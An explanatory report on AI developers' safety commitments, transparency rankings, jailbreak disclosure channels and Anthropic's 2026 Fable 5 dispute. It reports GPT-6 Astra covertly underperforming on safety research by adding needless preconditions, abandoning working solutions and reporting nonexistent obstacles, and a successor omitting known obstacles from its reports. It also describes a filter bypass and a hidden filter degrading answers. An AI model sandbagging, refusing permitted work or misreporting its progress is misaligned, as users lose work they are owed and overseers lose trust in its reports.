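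*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether 16 companies kept the eight commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangers and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company scored on an item if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%.

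The scores measure how well companies documented their compliance, which could be better or worse than the compliance itself. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to produce evidence. More seriously, the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. They averaged 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero, but a company has good reason not to disclose how it prevents their theft. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges require companies to publish proof, for instance in a report six months later.

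The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score in 2025 was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies avoid very low scores because they are embarrassing, but have little incentive to aim for very high ones. In the White House study, by contrast, the Forum's six members took the top six places.

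Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech used the least demanding standard in their October 2026 study. They gave a company credit for recognising a risk in public, even if it described no response. They still estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Companies with the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. The researchers invited 173 companies to correct errors or supply missing documents, and only 16 replied.

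Three different companies lead the three rankings of AI developers, so a developer can advertise the one that suits it. The rankings probably encourage developers to publish more. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index, and the institute listed a more detailed safety framework among Meta's improvements. The grade for that framework does not measure whether Meta's models became any safer.

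### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the practice that developers have copied most widely, and the dates give some clues about why.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its own |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes one, and days later 16 companies promise at the Seoul summit to do the same |
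| February 2025 | The Seoul promise falls due, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish |
| September 2025 | California passes a law requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have a framework |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies with the same basic design as Anthropic's within eight months, before any joint pledge or law required them to. METR had introduced the concept in 2023, and the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit that November, so both companies may have been responding to METR and the government as much as imitating Anthropic.

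The Seoul pledge explains the timing of the later frameworks much better than imitation does. Companies that were simply copying a rival would have had no reason to publish in such numbers in the month of the deadline. The joint promise also made each company more confident that its rivals would publish, and in the lead-or-follow game a company needs that confidence before it will disclose. But by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, four more companies had joined the original 16, and at least eight of the 20 signatories had no framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

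Most of these companies adopted a framework before California's law. The law may explain why they maintain them, since the institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Some later adopters copied only part of the earlier frameworks. METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and rules on how often to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine, as did Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, but the Canadian company Cohere had only four. Five companies left out the most commonly missing element, an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Without it, weak testing can make a model appear to fall below the company's own danger thresholds.

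### The retreat from promises to pause

The most demanding promise in the early frameworks was to stop developing or releasing a model if the company could not make it safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. One of the institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

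Anthropic made the clearest break from earlier commitments in early 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's stated reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones paused. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy a plan of action with no real commitments, and said the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thought the provisions most likely to matter were the regular risk reports, the published roadmap of safety work, and the requirement that senior executives and the board approve big advances in capability.

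OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their promises depend on rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy also had an exception that applied if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The early promises were therefore less absolute than they sounded, but the exceptions applied only in particular circumstances, whereas Anthropic's new policy removed the general rule.

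In its framework, Meta had said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Meta and the other three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has set out the general case for flexibility. A company that holds itself to a fixed limit on risk may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. It could instead consider only how much risk its model adds to what already exists.

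The Forum acknowledges that the second approach can lead to "risk creep". Suppose the AI models already on the market create a 2% chance of a disaster each year. A company that accepts a total risk of no more than 1% would have to stop, although the danger from its rivals' models would remain. A company that limits only the risk its own model adds, to 0.1 percentage points, could go ahead. But if ten new models each add 0.1 points, the total reaches 3% even though every company has stayed within its limit.

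The competitive argument is strongest when a rival already sells a model as dangerous as the one a company is thinking of holding back. It is much weaker for the leading company, because no rival has created that danger yet. Mowshowitz made a related criticism of Anthropic, saying that while it leads, it should at least follow the rules it recommends for the whole industry.

Legal duties may also encourage vaguer promises. California's law requires the developers it covers to comply with whatever they publish, which gives them a reason to publish less demanding commitments.

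In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute observed that neither had offered to move first, and that the proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause. A conditional promise is easier to believe than a promise to stop alone because keeping it requires less sacrifice, but it will have no effect unless somebody negotiates the agreement.

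### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compared the ways researchers can report jailbreaks to developers so that they can be fixed. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager who has found jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. Both have an interest in better treatment for people who do this work, but they also have direct experience of the reporting channels they describe.

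| Company | Channel for jailbreaks | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (cyberattacks) | Open programme for the model Fable 5 | No payment, and researchers must agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic (weapons of mass destruction) | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | Researchers may not discuss even repaired flaws without consent |
| OpenAI (weapons of mass destruction) | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
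| Google DeepMind | Feedback forms inside the product | Nowhere to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Its bug bounty excludes problems with models |
| Meta | None that the article identifies | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, which is hard to reconcile with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. The two may be describing different programmes, and a researcher with a dangerous finding would need to know which account applies.

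Criminals could use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. This risk supports delaying publication and can justify withholding the dangerous answers permanently, but it is not a reason for a researcher to stay silent about a flaw the company has already repaired. The confidentiality agreements also leave unclear whether someone who finds a universal jailbreak in one company's model may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt coordinated disclosure, as the software industry did.

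Anthropic already lets researchers in its cyberattack programme publish and warn other companies. It opened that programme after the US government suspended access to Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them has stopped working. But Anthropic could keep such instructions confidential and still let researchers say that they had found a jailbreak and when the company fixed it.

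Developers also decide how serious the reports they receive are, often by unpublished standards. They advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to classify a successful attack as minor. Gleave's organisation has close contacts at several companies, but found that they still disputed its ratings and set their own timetables for repairs. An agreed severity scale for cyberattacks is beginning to emerge, though a company could apply even a good scale too leniently if nobody checked.

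Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which do not suit a programme for ordinary software bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about the time needed, it would presumably want to know about the worst cases. Its feedback form lets users mark an answer as unsafe but has no space to explain how to reproduce the problem.

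In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have been disorganised. But legal scholars have also warned that developers may avoid documenting risks because an injured person could later use the record to prove negligence, and ignoring a report creates less of a record than answering it.

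Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and publish statistics after a fixed delay. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, which coordinates software disclosure. The tool works only if developers choose to respond.

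### OpenAI's report on covert underperformance

Companies sometimes publish failures that no outsider has reported. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without telling the researchers. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, staff noticed the problem in August, when Astra kept adding unnecessary preconditions, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a study of sabotage by AI models, then advanced quickly after switching to a different model.

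OpenAI tested Astra on pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. OpenAI then removed some attempts to see what explained the gap.

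| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without those in which the model's reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without those in which its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap nearly disappears in the last row, which suggests that the underperformance was related to ethical doubts about the work. The doubts may not have caused it, because the tasks that prompted them may have differed in other ways. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation. The gap grew during one stage of training, but the company could not identify the exact cause.

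This admission gave customers reason to wonder whether the model covertly underperforms on other tasks too. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring had mostly missed the problem. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz praised the company for publishing findings that looked "extremely terrible", but quoted safety researchers who found them frightening. One of the researchers, Nate Soares, took the report as a sign that OpenAI did not understand its models well enough to let them help build their successors.

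Outsiders can check part of the report by writing their own pairs of tasks and trying them on Astra or a competitor's model, though they cannot read OpenAI's internal records. The report's main weakness is that it came out about eleven weeks after the first sign of trouble. During that time, anyone outside the company using Astra for safety research could have mistaken its poor work for evidence against the idea they were testing.

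OpenAI had handled an earlier problem differently, disclosing it together with its response. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model that worked on long tasks, and reported that OpenAI had paused its own staff's access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In November, OpenAI had no complete fix to announce. The system card for its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted, disclosed that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

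### METR's reviews and what Anthropic withheld

Anthropic has gone further than other developers in publishing its own risk assessments alongside outside criticism. The first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk of the company's models acting against the company "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it in October 2025 with an internal review and another by METR.

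Later reviews led to changes in the company's reports or openly disagreed with them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version, and expected Anthropic to change the public text to match. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

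In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less confident in Anthropic's safeguards and in its evidence that the models were aligned. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

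Anthropic did not use its right to veto that review, but having the right makes the review's favourable findings less convincing, because readers would never see a review that a company had blocked.

METR had better terms for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have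 already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR published several unwelcome conclusions, which shows that Anthropic did not use its redaction power to suppress them. Readers still cannot tell whether a particular redaction protected a research secret or an embarrassing fact, but because METR had the right to flag important redactions, they know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

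METR's independence also matters more when nobody else can see the data. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies let it use their models for free and decide whether to give it access. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything that would help the company's competitors.

Other developers have been more willing to take part when several do so together, which spares each company the risk of being the only one with bad news. In February and March 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's trial assessment of the dangers of AI agents used inside the companies. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

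### When withholding is defensible

Some information would be dangerous to publish, whatever the effect on a company's reputation. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes their statement that they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

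The case for secrecy is strong here because only an attacker would need the method. Organisations can protect themselves without knowing it by moving to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards based on different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. The companies planned to move their own systems by mid-2027. However, a customer judging whether a developer's safeguards are reliable does need some evidence of how they failed.

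Readers also had some confirmation from sources other than the two AI companies, which benefit from looking powerful. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries part of a "significant threat", and that American security agencies judged the threat not yet immediate or widespread. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details.

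Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when the danger was smaller. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without giving criminals an attack they could use.

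The December decision also had critics on the other side. The NSA had reportedly asked both companies to suspend this research altogether, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν* quotes them as adding that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. By that reasoning, other cryptographers should eventually be able to examine the new methods.

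It is hard to say when that should happen. A software vendor can usually repair a flaw within 90 days, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. New standards will not protect messages already copied, so publishing the methods could expose old secrets even after every system has adopted those standards.

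## The Fable 5 jailbreak dispute of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released a version of a model it had held back in April for fear of misuse, saying new safeguards made it safe for the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users because researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass trivial. Its critics in the administration thought a company famous for warning about AI should not play down a flaw in its own product.

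### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could turn a short prompt into a passable essay or news story. It published a small version and withheld the full one, citing the risk that people would mass-produce deceptive text. News outlets soon described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its claims without access to the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the paper that introduced GPT-2.

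OpenAI called its decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 an experiment. Nine months was a fairly short delay for the sake of caution about an unfamiliar technology, though critics remember GPT-2 as a false alarm.

Anthropic had stronger evidence in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that defend or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether that model and its successor, Mythos 5, could attack a simulated company network. Each completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The institute judged both capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks once inside. But neither could finish the exercise when some basic defences were added, and Mythos 5 failed to take over a simulated industrial control system.

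A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, so critics often dismiss such warnings as marketing. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) described companies racing to show investors what their models can do while warning that the technology is outpacing safety measures. Fortune (2026) reported that the June launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which gave critics another reason to doubt its warnings. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a related accusation in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

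A warning can be true even if it is also good advertising. The British tests support much of what Anthropic said about the models' hacking abilities, and withholding Mythos cost the company sales. Suspicion about motives is more useful for judging claims that nobody can test yet, such as forecasts of catastrophe.

### What Anthropic promised at the launch

On 9 June Anthropic launched one model in two forms. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5, which kept all the safeguards on. The public got access to a Mythos-level model less than three months after the first handful of users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

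Fable 5 and Mythos share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that with the safeguards off, the model built a working attack in 88.4% of 250 attempts on a stripped-down version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8, the company's best public model until then, managed 8.8%. Fable 5's filters were supposed to limit users to roughly Opus 4.8's hacking ability by passing any request about hacking to that model. They also passed on most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.

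Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model "that we've made safe for general use". Outside testers in its bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A partner also sent single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. In a test involving flaws in the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 steps to do so.

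In the same announcement, the company disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing. It wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was "likely impossible", and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. A careful reader would therefore have expected people to find jailbreaks, though someone who read only the opening line would have thought the company was promising much more.

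Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first. The company's early data showed no interruption in more than 95% of sessions, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off a filter. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Most of those were science questions, which are probably more common in a test of AI ability than in ordinary use.

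### The hidden limit on AI research

The first outcry over Fable 5 concerned a different safeguard. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give subtly worse answers to people who appeared to be developing advanced language models. The company added that the change "will not be visible to the user". Its launch announcement described the other filters but omitted this one.

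Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might then build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a filter would also stop people who ignored the terms. Keeping the filter secret presumably made it harder to evade, since users who did not know they had triggered it had no reason to reword their requests.

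Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling" and said that a model that became less intelligent without telling him was "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics also worried about independent testing, because a researcher who got a poor result could not tell whether the model was weak or the filter had interfered.

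The company said that the limit affected 0.03% of traffic, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5 Rule That Weakened Results*. The low figure did not resolve the critics' objection, because as long as the limit was secret, even users whose requests were unaffected could not be sure that they had received the model's best answer.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It said it would still restrict this kind of work but would openly pass the requests to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company told WIRED, as quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. It recorded the change in a revised system card the next day.

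Anthropic had revealed this problem itself, but the experiments on stealing thunder offer little guidance because Anthropic planned to continue the concealment and disclosed it where few customers would look. The apology was better judged because Anthropic apologised for a mistaken tradeoff, which is a failure of judgement rather than honesty, and made a change that users could see.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

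Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and investor in Anthropic, had meanwhile found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

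Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the order a misunderstanding. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed what it believed to be the underlying report and found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a transparent and fair process for doing so.

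The administration feared that hostile foreigners could get past the safeguards and use the model's underlying abilities. Sacks also objected to the tone of Anthropic's response, saying that the "minimizing language" did not fit the company's brand as the safety company. Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks before the model became available again.

Anthropic may have had some warning of the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests probably came before the order, since afterwards there was nothing left to withdraw. If so, Anthropic knew officials were worried, even if it had not seen their evidence.

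On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's main evidence came from giving other models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic tried eight models on the single piece of attack code, and all of them, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is a strong argument against export controls in particular, because barring foreigners from an American model does little good if a Chinese one can do the same work.

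The comparison shows that the outputs in the report were ordinary, but a more ambitious attacker might have used the same method on harder targets. Even if the reported outputs were of little value, it would still be important to know whether the method could produce more dangerous ones. Anthropic said that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account of the testing covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

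The attack code also does not quite fit Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work. In its July explanation of the filters, the company wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of such code because criminals can build attacks from published flaws. The bypass therefore produced something the filters were supposed to stop, even if this example was harmless. Anthropic did not mention the code in its 12 June statement. It repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but not that the UK institute had made progress towards one. None of this made Anthropic's account false, but it gives Sacks's complaint about tone some basis.

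On the published evidence, Anthropic was still right that this bypass did not justify a recall. By Anthropic's account, the government's testers had praised both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Officials could reasonably have asked for a quick investigation and a repair while the model stayed on sale. They may have had unpublished evidence, but nobody has described it, so outsiders cannot take it into account.

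Independent testing also supported Anthropic's claim that a ban on all jailbreaks would affect every developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July by Adam Gleave's nonprofit FAR.AI, describes trying the same attacks on four leading models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for less than $300, and none in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If officials had ranked models by how easily someone could misuse them, they would have had little reason to start with Fable 5. They might answer that Fable 5 had more dangerous abilities behind its filters, so a rare failure could matter more than frequent failures in a weaker model. That is reasonable, but it supports judging a jailbreak by the harm it makes possible, which a ban on all jailbreaks would not do.

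### The new filter and the promises to the government

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method in Amazon's report. The filter works in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic said the answers that get through might contain some information but not enough to help an attacker.

A filter that misses 1% of attempts would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic combines its filters with monitoring, expecting an account with dozens of blocked requests to attract attention before one gets through. The company's unpopular rule on keeping customers' data served the same purpose.

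The new filter flags more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Almost all requests are legitimate, so even a small error rate affects many users. Suppose that 100 requests in a million come from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of everything else stops 99 attacks and flags about 20,000 legitimate requests. If catching the last attack means wrongly flagging 3% instead, the filter flags about 10,000 more. Programmers who keep getting answers from a weaker model may not think the extra protection is worth it.

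Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing. Earlier access might not have prevented the June dispute, because US officials had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Quick reporting is more relevant, because officials have less reason to assume the worst when the developer tells them about a bypass and how dangerous it is than when they hear about it from someone else.

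No safeguard could have met the reported demand to block every jailbreak. The government let Fable 5 return even though the new filter did not meet that demand.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software companies have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, for about two decades. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal for rating jailbreaks on that system. It drafted the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

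Anthropic's July draft scores jailbreaks on four criteria. Capability gain is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability is how easily someone could learn the method. The total score determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it.

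A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in software that thousands of companies used. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0 under this rule. Anthropic's own scale would then give a score of zero to a finding that recently embarrassed the company. The rule is still sensible, because an attacker gains little from tricking a guarded model into doing what an unguarded one does freely. Its weakness is that the baseline depends on what other developers release. If several of them release capable models with poor safeguards, jailbreaks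 of a careful company's model could all score lower even as the world becomes more dangerous.

In November the Frontier Model Forum published its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's, though nobody had confirmed that Anthropic helped to write it. The Forum scores each of four criteria from 0 to 3. The first two measure how severe a jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely someone is to use it.

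In an invented example, a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to uncover serious flaws in many banks' software, saving an expert several days on each. The prompt does not help with any other kind of attack. It took weeks to find, it needs a skilled user to steer it, and only the developer knows about it. The last column shows what the scores would be if someone later posted an automated version online.

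| Criterion | Reason for the first score | Known only to the developer | Posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Saves an expert several days | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | Many targets, but one kind of task | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled user | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Took weeks of work | 1 | 3 |
| **Total out of 12** | | **5** | **9** |

The model's abilities are the same in both columns, and the whole increase in points comes from publication, which supports coordinated disclosure. If free models became able to find the same flaws, the capability gain would fall to 0 and the finding would drop to the bottom of the scale.

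The scores also depend on judgement. Two raters could easily differ by a point on each row, which would put the first total anywhere from 1 to 9. A company rating its own model would be tempted to score it low, so the scale needs worked examples and an outside rater.

The standard was still a draft in early December. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members and reports that the Forum was taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. Even a final version would be voluntary and would not require a government to consult it before suspending another model.

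### Whether the reputation helped or hurt

A reputation for safety might have protected Anthropic by persuading officials that it would handle a flaw responsibly. It might also have led them to expect more of it than of other companies. Sacks's comment is the most direct evidence of these higher expectations, because he judged the company's words against its brand. Lambert similarly accused a company that works on aligning AI of building a misaligned product.

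In October Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear, and in June he accused it of minimising a danger. Someone who believes that the company says whatever suits its business could make both complaints without contradiction. But such a critic can treat a frightening statement as manipulation and a reassuring one as negligence, so a developer would do better to offer evidence that the critic's own experts can check.

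But other things could explain the order just as well. Anthropic had angered the administration earlier in the year by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Fable 5 also had stronger hacking abilities behind its filters than other public models, and Anthropic itself had written that models of this class "present significant risks". That could have alarmed officials even if they held Anthropic to the same standard as other developers.

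A single case with several plausible causes should change a reader's mind only slightly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a reputation for safety makes officials stricter. They would expect an order like this after 30% of such reports if it does, and after 20% if it doesn't, since the quarrel with the Pentagon and the model's strength could also lead to one. Seeing the order should then raise their confidence that a safety reputation has this effect to 60%.

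There is also some evidence that Anthropic's standing helped it. The company had been working with several government departments for weeks before the dispute, and its models were available again in less than three weeks. Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass, helped review the evidence and joined the work on the severity scale. We don't know whether a less trusted company would have waited longer. Bove points out that Anthropic's investors now also have to worry that the government might switch off the company's models again.

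The closest comparison is OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks. By the definitions both companies use, this was a more serious kind of failure than the narrow bypass of Fable 5. FAR.AI's testers had found no jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, so passing one test does not guarantee that a model will resist a different attack. The model was still OpenAI's flagship when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about it, so the discovery had evidently not led to a lasting suspension.

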